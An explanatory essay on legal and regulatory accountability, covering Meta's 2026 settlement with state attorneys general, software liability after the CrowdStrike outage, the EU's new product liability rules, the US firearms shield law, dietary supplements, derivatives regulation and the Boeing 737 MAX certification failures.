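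On 9 June, Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube followed on 13 July (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). No ruling on either appeal had appeared by early December.

The states' case was far larger. Most attorneys general had joined an investigation of Instagram in 2021, and dozens of them sued Meta in October 2023. On 18 August 2026 the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial before Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. Calvert (2026) reports in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that the four states wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties. They accused Meta of deceiving the public about the risks, of using features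 that made children use its apps compulsively, and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The states could win on deception without proving what had made any particular child ill. The trial was supposed to run to the end of October, but Meta settled in the second week.

### What Meta agreed to

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Its payments and some of its duties depend on whether its competitors accept similar terms. The table is based on *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

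| | Guaranteed | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the states | $12.2 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Daily limit, ages 13–17 | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook together | One hour on each platform |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long the daily limit lasts | Five years | Ten years |

The conditional payment is about $4.9 billion on these figures, though *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Calvert and Gioino, 2026) puts it at $5.3 billion. Accounts also differ on who has to join. Calvert names Google and TikTok, which would each have to pay the states about $5.3 billion as well, while Minnesota's list includes Snapchat.

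Meta must also interrupt teenagers who keep scrolling, silence notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, and offer a feed in chronological order. Parents can change some of these settings. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. Almost all the other requirements depend on this, because the limits don't apply to a 14-year-old who passes for 18.

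An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, and will report to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations do not otherwise bind the company. The states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, according to an expert quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), so parents and outside researchers will find it hard to judge whether the limits work. This arrangement is less open than air crash investigation, where the recommendations and the replies to them are public.

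Judge Gonzalez Rogers quickly approved the deal, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports.

### How many states?

News reports gave at least four different totals for the number of jurisdictions that settled with Meta. The official list has 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, for a total of 51 attorneys general. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) probably counts only the states that were still suing together in federal court. Others that joined the settlement had sued in their own courts or had not sued at all. Bansal and Hendrix give 52 attorneys general, perhaps because they included Texas, which settled on the same day.

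Texas had its own $1 billion agreement, which brings Meta's possible total to about $18 billion. The other two states missing from the deal are Florida, which is still suing and said the others had settled for "peanuts", and New Mexico (Keller, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, 2026). New Mexico's attorney general complained that the deal left out protections for children that his state had already won at trial (Fortune, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026).

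TikTok settled with Alabama in September. It will pay the state $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle too. Keller finds TikTok's promises on product design weak compared with Meta's. This deal with one state falls far short of the industry-wide rules that Meta's conditional payment was meant to encourage.

### Is it like the tobacco settlement?

Many commentators called the agreement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment, and the two cases have a lot in common. In both, leaked documents showed what the companies knew, and discovery produced many more. States could bring claims that did not depend on one person's medical history, and the companies settled with the states while individuals remained free to sue.

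Even the conditional payment has a partial precedent, although Keller knows of no other company that has paid state officials a bounty for imposing rules on its competitors. The 1998 tobacco settlement let manufacturers reduce their payments to a state if they lost sales to companies outside the deal. They could not do so if the state made those companies set money aside for future claims. Both agreements gave states a financial reason to impose requirements on the settling companies' rivals. Meta's goes further because it also covers how rivals design their products.

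The financial pressure on Meta is much weaker than it was on the tobacco companies. Its guaranteed payment, spread over ten years, averages $1.2 billion a year, or about two days' revenue at its 2025 level. The tobacco payments worked like a tax on cigarettes, but Meta's payment does not grow if teenagers spend more time on Instagram. It therefore gives the company no continuing reason to reduce that time, and any change has to come from the design rules.

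### Does social media cause the harm?

The evidence against cigarettes was also much stronger than the evidence against social media. In *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, a Meta spokesperson tells ABC News that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Many researchers with no stake in the company have doubts too. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the whole population.

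Other studies do point to harm. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and in 2022 the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin showed that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. In an earlier experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to give up Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being improved slightly. These studies separate cause from coincidence better than surveys do, but their subjects were college students and adults, and the first covers Facebook before it had an endless feed of recommended videos.

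Under the rule of thumb from the asbestos cases, the evidence of causation is much weaker for social media than for tobacco. The Surgeon General's 2023 advisory cited a study in which teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the usual risk of poor mental health. Even if social media caused all of the difference, it would account for about half of the cases in that group, which only just reaches the threshold of "more likely than not". For smoking and lung cancer, the share is about nine-tenths. Unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online, which could explain some of the difference.

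Christian Sandvig, who studies digital media, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) that there is "a consensus that the platforms are causing harm". This seems right if it means that they harm some children, for example by connecting them with predators. It is too strong if it means that they caused the general decline in teenagers' mental health. But a small average effect can hide serious damage to a minority, and Kaley's jury only had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in what happened to her.

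### Has accountability caught up?

A court can enforce the settlement, but it does not restrict infinite scroll, the feature at the centre of the Los Angeles trial, and it lets Meta keep recommending posts by algorithm unless a teenager chooses otherwise. It also does not resolve claims by individuals and school districts. All of Meta's duties end after ten years. Google and Snap have made no comparable agreement with the states.

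States may not be able to fill these gaps by passing laws. Keller argues that private settlements let governments obtain what the First Amendment's protection of free speech would stop them from ordering. Lawfare gives the example of hidden like counts. The Ninth Circuit blocked a similar rule in a California law in 2025, so a state that tried to impose Meta's terms on an unwilling competitor might well lose. The conditional payment is therefore more important than it looks, because competitors' consent may be the only reliable way to bind them.

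Other governments have more freedom to regulate platforms. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to protect children from harmful material and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own design. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and automatic playback broke this rule. These laws apply to whole classes of companies, whether or not a company has agreed to them.

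The events of 2026 do not count as closure for social media in the United States, because most of the industry is under no comparable duty and Meta's changes are too recent to assess. Twenty years have passed since Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over, and five since Haugen released her documents.

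## Where has accountability never arrived?

Social media companies began to pay once lawyers found claims that Section 230 did not block. Nothing similar has happened in the United States for most software, firearms or dietary supplements, although people have known for decades that all three cause harm. Each industry has defenders who think the law should leave it alone, and some of their arguments are good.

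### Why software companies seldom pay

Most software failures cause people to lose money, time or data, and in the United States they can seldom recover those losses from the company that wrote the program. Courts do hold companies liable when software injures someone. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over a fatal Toyota crash after an expert who had studied the source code for the car's throttle testified that it was defective.

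One reason is the licence, in which a customer who installs a program usually agrees to take it "as is", with no promise that it works, and to accept damages no higher than the price. American commercial law allows such terms if they are conspicuous, and since the mid-1990s courts have mostly enforced them even when the customer sees them only after paying. A construction company called Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital, and a bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 Washington's highest court held that the licence limited Mortenson's damages to the price of the software.

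Donald MacPherson had no contract with Buick, so he sued for negligence. Such suits seldom succeed over software because of the economic loss rule, under which a careless producer pays for injuries and damage to other property but not for purely financial losses. Courts adopted the rule partly because financial losses spread widely. If a program fails and closes an airport, the airlines lose money, and so do hotels, taxi drivers and firms whose staff miss meetings. Judge Cardozo, who had decided MacPherson's case, refused in 1931 to make accountants liable in negligence to a lender who had relied on their audit, because he feared liability without limit.

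Small losses can also go uncompensated. If a failure costs ten million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, yet nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. A class action could combine the claims, but many licences have clauses that make customers go to private arbitration one at a time. The Supreme Court upheld that kind of clause in 2011, in a case about a $30 charge on a mobile phone.

Even a victim with a large claim and no contract barring it has to show that the program was defective. Inspectors could test a boiler at one and a half times its working pressure, but software has no equivalent test. Every large program contains bugs, and whether a bug does damage may depend on what else is running on the machine.

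Often a software flaw also causes harm only when a criminal exploits it, and courts hesitate to hold one party liable for another's crime. In 2017 hackers used a flaw in a free program to steal data on about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. The volunteers who wrote the program had published a fix two months earlier, but Equifax had not installed it. Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million. It seems fair that the volunteers paid nothing, but companies that sell insecure software for profit usually pay nothing either.

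Software companies reply that customers get cheap programs and constant improvements in return, and that a small firm can sell a program without insuring itself against the largest loss any customer might suffer. This argument is strong when a business chooses to use a cheap program for something critical, but weaker for security flaws. Buyers can't see the flaws, so they can't reward a company that avoids them, and hackers use infected computers to attack people who never agreed to the licence. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making companies liable for insecure software, with protection for those that followed good practice, but Congress did not pass such a law.

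### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Parametrix, a firm that models cyber risks for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. No hacker was involved and the cause was soon clear, so the legal disputes were mainly about contracts and financial loss.

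Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights, put its losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. The two companies also argued about why Delta took longer to recover than other airlines. According to Fortune (2024), Delta's chief executive complained that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, while CrowdStrike said its own chief executive had offered help and got no answer.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe, of a Georgia state court, let Delta continue with most of its claims against CrowdStrike. Reuters' headline about the ruling, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), seems to contradict Transportation Today's, *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes Ellerbe's reason for allowing the gross negligence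 claim, which was that Delta had alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. But she refused to set aside the economic loss rule, because two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have written a different contract.

Delta's contract with CrowdStrike may matter more than the number of surviving claims. It excludes indirect losses and, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, could limit what CrowdStrike owes to single-digit millions of dollars. If the limit were $5 million, Delta would recover 1% of what it says it lost. In Shavell's model, a company that expects to pay no more than $5 million has as little reason to take care as a judgment-proof firm with $5 million in assets. Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence, so Delta's best hope of a large award is to prove that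 CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, not just careless.

Stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, but they did no better. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their suit in June 2025 because the law that deregulated American airlines overrides most state-law claims related to airline services.

CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them, without a court order. A security company has an obvious commercial reason to make these changes after its product shuts down customers' computers, and that is probably the best evidence for leaving such matters to the market.

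### What the European Union has changed

The European Union has extended strict liability to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disagreed about whether a program was a product. The new directive removes several obstacles that victims face in the United States.

| Obstacle | What the directive does |
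|---|---|
| Licence terms | Forbids contracts that limit what a company owes an injured person |
| Proving a defect | Presumes one, unless the company can rebut it, if the company withholds evidence, the product broke relevant safety rules, or it obviously malfunctioned |
| Attackers | Keeps the company fully liable if the product was defective, even if someone else's act also contributed |
| Missing security updates | Holds the company liable if it was in a position to supply them |
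| Purely financial loss | Leaves it out |

The restrictions in the last row limit the directive's effect considerably. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. Property and data used only for work do not count. A family could claim for photographs lost to a faulty update, but an airline in Delta's position could not claim for its losses. The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business.

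The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 law. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither law. The EU corrected it in May.

National governments had until the same date to write the directive into their own law, and many were late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 countries, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, and five, including Spain, had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but on 4 December Austria still had only a ministry's draft. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027,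 three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). The delays matter to victims because a directive binds governments, not companies. Someone in a country without the new law generally cannot sue a manufacturer under the directive itself, although judges must interpret existing law to fit it where they can.

The Cyber Resilience Act binds companies directly, but so far it mostly requires them to report problems. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident or a flaw in their product that attackers are exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that a full notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of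 a remedy for a flaw or within a month for an incident.

The duty to make products secure starts later, in December 2027, when cybersecurity becomes a condition of selling digital products in the EU (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Companies will have to ship products without known exploitable flaws and normally supply security updates for at least five years. Löw (2026) reports in *CRA-Gesetz* that Germany has chosen its federal cybersecurity office to enforce the rules, with the power to have unsafe products taken off the market. The security and product liability laws should then reinforce each other, because a victim who shows that a product broke a relevant security requirement will not have to prove separately that it was defective.

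Europe has therefore not reached closure for software, but it has set a date for the main duty.

### Firearms and the shield of 2005

Guns killed more than 46,000 people in the United States in 2023, more than half of them by suicide. In autumn 1998, as the states were settling with the tobacco companies, New Orleans and Chicago sued gun manufacturers, and about thirty other cities and counties followed. They copied the states' approach by suing for their own costs, in this case for policing and medical care. They argued that manufacturers left out safety locks and kept supplying dealers whose guns regularly ended up with criminals.

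In March 2000 Smith & Wesson broke with the rest of the gun industry, as Liggett had done in tobacco, and agreed with the Clinton administration to fit locks to its guns and supervise its dealers. No other large manufacturer signed the agreement. Smokers had not deserted Liggett, but gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson, and its sales fell sharply. The next year its British parent sold it for $15 million, after paying more than $110 million for it in 1987.

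Most judges dismissed the cities' lawsuits against the gun industry, though the highest courts of Ohio and Indiana let some continue. The industry then asked Congress for protection, and in October 2005 President Bush signed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It bars lawsuits against manufacturers and sellers over harm from the criminal misuse of their guns, and it ended many pending cases.

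People can still sue when a defect in a gun injures someone, or when a shop sells a gun to an obviously dangerous buyer. They can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation led to the harm. Regulators do not make up for the missing lawsuits. In the 1970s Congress stopped the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which sets safety rules for toy guns, from regulating firearms.

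The exception for marketing laws produced the best-known payment. In 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a rifle made by Remington. Nine families sued, and in 2019 Connecticut's highest court let them argue that Remington's advertising had promoted the rifle for assaults on people, in violation of the state's unfair trade practices law. They settled for $73 million in February 2022. Remington had gone bankrupt by then and its insurers paid, so the settlement could not change how it sold rifles. The 2019 ruling influenced New York and several other states, which passed laws on how companies sell and market guns, written to fit the exception.

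Mexico made a broader claim, accusing seven American manufacturers and a distributor of helping dealers who supplied its drug cartels. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the 2005 Act barred the suit. Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided any particular illegal sales, and merely knowing that some dealers broke the law was not enough. The title of Just Security's article, *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, seems right, because the Court did not decide whether the exception covers laws like Connecticut's. In a separate opinion, summarised by the Federalist Society, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Congress had wanted legislatures, not courts, to control gun regulation.

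Besides Jackson's point, the case for the shield is that a gun used in a murder has worked as designed and the person who fired it is to blame. Nobody expects a car maker to pay when robbers escape in one of its cars. Manufacturers also feared that thirty lawsuits could ruin them even if they won every one.

The gun industry's legal shield matters mainly in the stronger cases, because ordinary negligence law already protects companies from most claims over other people's crimes. In 2002 two snipers killed ten people around Washington with a rifle from a Tacoma shop where more than 200 guns were unaccounted for. In 2004 the shop and the rifle's manufacturer, Bushmaster, paid the victims $2.5 million. Today the shop might still have to pay, under the shield's exceptions for sellers, but Bushmaster probably would not.

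### Dietary supplements and the burden of proof

In 1989 contaminated batches of L-tryptophan, an amino acid that people took as a sleeping aid, gave more than 1,500 Americans a painful muscle disease and killed at least 37. Similar poisonings had led to stronger drug laws in 1938 and 1962. The FDA planned stricter rules, but manufacturers and health-food shops persuaded their customers that the government would take away their vitamins. One television advertisement showed armed agents raiding the actor Mel Gibson's house over vitamin C. People wrote to Congress in large numbers, and in October 1994 it passed a law that made supplements harder to regulate.

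The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act treats supplements as a kind of food. A company can sell one without getting approval or proving that it is safe, although it must send the FDA some evidence 75 days before selling an ingredient that was not on the market in 1994. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the FDA usually has to prove that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk" when people take it as the label suggests. If the company goes to court, the judge does not have to defer to the agency's view of the evidence.

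Companies sold ephedra, a Chinese herb containing the stimulant ephedrine, for weight loss and energy. Ephedrine raises blood pressure, and by the mid-1990s the FDA had hundreds of reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths among users. In 1997 it proposed to limit the dose and require warnings. The industry objected, and in 1999 Congress's audit agency agreed that the reports were too weak to justify the FDA's specific dose limit. The FDA withdrew most of the proposal in 2000.

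Such reports are poor evidence because some users would have had strokes anyway. A clinical trial would have been better, but trials are usually too small to detect rare harms. If a supplement causes a stroke in one of every 10,000 users, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of finding no strokes caused by it. Researchers would need about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Among a million users, the supplement would cause about 100 strokes.

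Companies also had information that the FDA lacked, and no law made them share it. Metabolife, the market leader, told the FDA in 1998 that it had never received a report of a serious health problem. In 2002, during a criminal investigation, it handed over more than 13,000 customer complaints.

In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had been taking ephedra, died of heatstroke. Later that month RAND researchers published a review of the trials, which found modest short-term weight loss and at least twice the usual odds of psychiatric, heart and stomach symptoms. The FDA then stopped trying to identify a dangerous dose and argued instead that any risk was "unreasonable" if it outweighed such a small benefit. Its ban on ephedra took effect in April 2004, almost ten years after the Act. A manufacturer persuaded a judge in Utah to reject the ban for low doses, and the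 FDA did not win the appeal until August 2006.

Companies sold a similar stimulant, phenylpropanolamine, as a medicine, in cold remedies and diet pills. In October 2000 researchers at Yale linked it to strokes in young women. Within weeks the FDA asked manufacturers to stop selling it, and most did. Doctors had been publishing worrying cases for some twenty years, so drug regulation was not quick either, but the FDA needed only one good study to act.

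Courts and insurers acted on ephedra before the FDA could. The 1994 Act did not stop injured customers from suing, and as claims grew, insurance became expensive or unavailable. Twinlab, a large manufacturer, dropped ephedra in 2003 and cited the cost of insurance as one reason. The retail chain GNC stopped selling it the same year, and Metabolife went bankrupt in 2005.

Defenders of the Act say that adults should be free to take vitamins and herbs without waiting for trials that nobody will pay for. Companies usually can't patent a herb, so requiring drug-style proof would take many harmless products off the shelves. This argument is much more persuasive for vitamin C than for a weight-loss stimulant. In 2015 Andrew Geller and colleagues estimated that supplements send about 23,000 Americans a year to emergency departments, often young adults with heart symptoms from weight-loss and energy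 products. Congress could let companies keep selling supplements freely and still make them disclose what they know. It moved in that direction in 2006 by requiring them to report serious injuries.

### Four obstacles

| Obstacle | Clearest example | What it prevents | What has got round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shield won by the industry | Firearms | Most suits over criminal misuse, including strong ones | State laws on marketing |
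| Contract terms | Software for businesses | Recovery of more than a small part of the loss | In principle, proof of gross negligence |
| Scattered losses | Software for consumers | Suits that cost more than they could win | Class actions, where the licence allows them |
| Burden of proof on the regulator | Supplements | Early action on incomplete evidence | Lawsuits, insurers and, eventually, a ban |

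The burden of proof protected producers least, because it delayed one institution and left the others free to act. Gun makers have much better protection because Congress restricted both the courts and the safety regulator. Rules that courts had developed for other kinds of business already protected software companies, so those companies did not need a special law.

Removing a legal obstacle may not be enough. Most of the cities that sued gun makers were losing in court before the 2005 Act, so repealing it would probably revive only the better claims. If American courts ignored every software licence, the economic loss rule would still block most negligence suits. Even the EU, which overrode licence terms by statute, chose not to make software companies pay for purely financial losses.

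## Does accountability last, and can it go too far?

Legislators can take away a regulator's powers, as Congress did with dietary supplements in 1994, and an agency can stop enforcing a rule that is still law. A rule may also last but do more harm than good, as critics have long said of the 1962 American drug law.

### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, an interest rate or a company's debt. In a swap, a common kind of derivative, two parties exchange payments. A company with a variable-rate loan might pay a bank a fixed rate and receive a variable one, which protects the company if rates rise, as long as the bank can pay. On an exchange, a clearinghouse takes on the risk that one side can't pay by guaranteeing both sides of each trade. It collects a deposit, called margin, and requires whoever lost money that day to add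 more. Swaps were private contracts without a clearinghouse, and outsiders could not see who owed what to whom.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges, exempted many swaps from most of its rules in 1993. On 7 May 1998 its head, Brooksley Born, asked in a published paper whether the exemption still made sense. According to *Lessons Learned?*, a case study of the episode, the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve objected within hours. They feared that merely asking would cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal. The fear was reasonable because the law generally banned futures traded off an exchange, and a court might have refused to enforce a swap that resembled a futures contract.

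The Treasury then drafted a bill to stop the CFTC from acting. Born told a Senate committee (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998) that payments on the main kinds of swap were calculated on sums totaling $28.7 trillion, two and a half times as much as at the end of 1994. The contracts themselves were worth perhaps $860 billion. She also quoted the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, who had said that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was until something tested it.

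That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. Under Kingdon's theory, the crisis should have opened a policy window for Born, but her opponents used it instead. Congress temporarily froze her agency's powers over swaps. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees asked a group of senior regulators for advice. According to a later U.S. Senate hearing, the chairmen were worried about both the turmoil and the chance that the CFTC might act alone. In December 2000, Congress removed most swaps between large investors from the agency's jurisdiction.

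By 2008 the insurer AIG had sold swaps that guaranteed other firms against losses on mortgage investments, without setting aside nearly enough money to pay. The government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made traders report all swaps and put standard ones through clearinghouses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025), clearinghouses handled about 10% of credit derivatives worldwide in mid-2010 and 65% at the end of 2023, and their share of interest-rate derivatives rose from 16% in 2007 to about 76%.

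It is less clear how much the law of 2000 contributed to the crisis. The chairman of the CFTC told the official inquiry in 2010 that derivatives had "played a central role", while the Cato Institute mainly blames mortgage investments and other borrowing. Cato is probably right about where most of the money went. But swaps account for AIG's collapse and much of the panic, because banks could not tell which of their trading partners were about to fail. Born had asked questions but had not proposed a rule, so nobody can say what she would have prevented.

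### The regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks financial rules follow a cycle, which he calls the "regulatory sine curve". As Coffee (2012) explains in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, investors are numerous and badly organised, so banks usually win contests over regulation. A crash makes the public angry enough for a politician to organise them, and Congress passes a strict law. Then the anger fades, but the banks' lobbyists remain. They get agencies to write weak rules, enforcement slackens, and eventually Congress trims the law.

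The laws that followed the crash of 1929 lasted about fifty years before this happened. According to Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Dodd-Frank lasted only a few, partly because the public never had a clear idea who the villains of 2008 were. The table shows how differently the parts of Dodd-Frank had fared by then.

| Part of the Dodd-Frank Act | Position in 2018 |
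|---|---|
| Clearing and reporting of swaps | In force, though banks had moved some trades to foreign subsidiaries |
| Limits on banks trading for their own profit | In force since 2015, but regulators planned to loosen them |
| Stricter supervision of banks with over $50 billion in assets | Congress had raised the threshold to $250 billion |
| Limits on bankers' bonuses | Regulators had never adopted them |
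| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Run by a critic who had called it a "sick, sad joke" |

Coffee concedes that $50 billion was probably too low, but notes that Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before 2008, would have fallen between the two thresholds. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, also fell between them. Federal Reserve reviewers partly blamed the looser rules for the failure. They also found that supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems but failed to make it fix them. Stricter testing might still have missed the danger, because the bank lost money when interest rates rose, and the official stress tests of the time were based on falling rates.

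Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has almost the opposite complaint, that Congress passes bad laws in a crisis and then can't get rid of them. She argues that legislators have to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they use proposals designed for other purposes. *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* gives the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. Congress copied the act's rule on auditing companies' internal controls from a 1991 banking law, without asking whether it suited every publicly traded company. The rule was very expensive for small firms, and Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest. Romano sees such ready-made remedies as a main cause of bad law, although they helped to get the drug laws passed.

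Romano wants such laws to expire after a set period, such as five years, unless Congress renews them. A panel of independent experts would first study each law's costs and benefits, and Congress would have to vote on the panel's recommendation. Coffee objects to expiry dates and would leave corrections to the agencies, which he thinks usually fix real flaws fairly soon. Romano replies that if banks dominate the agencies, as Coffee says, they would find a public review in Congress harder to control.

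That is a good answer to Coffee's argument about agencies, but it doesn't deal with the sine curve. Banks now need a majority to repeal a law, whereas if the law expired, its supporters would need a majority to renew it, several years after the public had lost interest. A deadline's effect also depends on what expires. Congress's authorisation for the CFTC's funding ran out in 2013 and had not been renewed by March 2025, yet the agency carried on because its powers did not expire and Congress kept voting it money each year.

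Both scholars can be partly right, because different provisions face different opponents. Swap clearing survived with some support from the industry. The Congressional Research Service cites a paper in which the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the traders' trade group, credits clearing with reducing market stress during the pandemic. But hardly any organised group with comparable resources stood to gain from limits on bonuses.

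### What *Policy Shock* found

*Policy Shock*, a comparative book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, examines how rules change after a crisis, not how often they change. In its final chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say they chose cases where some change usually followed, so the book cannot show that crises generally lead to regulation.

*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), an earlier presentation by one of the editors, lists factors that seemed to separate real reform from cosmetic reform. They include the scale of the harm, repeated disasters, and whether officials had already worked on a reform that had stalled. It also matters whether people think the same thing could happen to them, which depends on more than distance. Germany, which had first legislated to abandon nuclear power in 2002, shut eight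 reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident and the last three in 2023, while neighbouring France kept nuclear power as its main source of electricity.

The book's best evidence on fading attention comes from the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster. In April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest oil spill in American history, about 4.9 million barrels. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counted articles on offshore oil and gas in two leading newspapers. There were 20 in March and more than 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its usual level. Congress held only one hearing with a substantial discussion of offshore regulation in the fourteen years before the spill, then 13 in 2010 and three in 2012. In March 2010, the share of Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment was 15 percentage points larger than the share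 who did the opposite. The spill briefly reversed this, but a year later growth led by 18 points.

The government's most dramatic response was to abolish the Minerals Management Service, which had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated their safety. Three new agencies took over the three jobs. Carrigan found that the staff went on working together much as before. He defends this kind of symbolic reform on the unusual ground that it satisfies the demand for action without committing the country to a policy that people will soon stop wanting. This defence depends on voters' calmer views being their real ones, but voters may simply have forgotten the danger.

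Other changes were more substantial. The government made oil companies adopt safety management plans that the industry's own association had recommended for years, and tightened the rules on well design and blowout prevention equipment. The regulator had been working on the safety plans since the early 1990s, which fits Balleisen's point about stalled reforms.

The book recommends permanent bodies of expert investigators, like the one that studies American air crashes. Bass Connections' *Regulatory Disaster Scene Investigation*, a related project at Duke University, contrasts them with the one-off commissions that governments usually appoint. A permanent body can keep following up on its recommendations after press coverage ends.

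### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation had such investigators, and a regulator with nearly a century of experience. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had come to know less than Boeing about the aircraft it was certifying.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it has long authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to check on its behalf. A programme it created in 2005 let a company run its own unit of these employees and choose who joined. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them.

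The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. It relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly if the reading stayed wrong. Boeing originally told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and made the software work at low speeds as well. The FAA had left the safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing, and several key FAA specialists did not learn of the change.

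Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong commercial reason to keep training short. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Most of the money was compensation to airlines.

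In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Weeks earlier, Congress had passed a law pressing the FAA to delegate more. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people. China, the European Union and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

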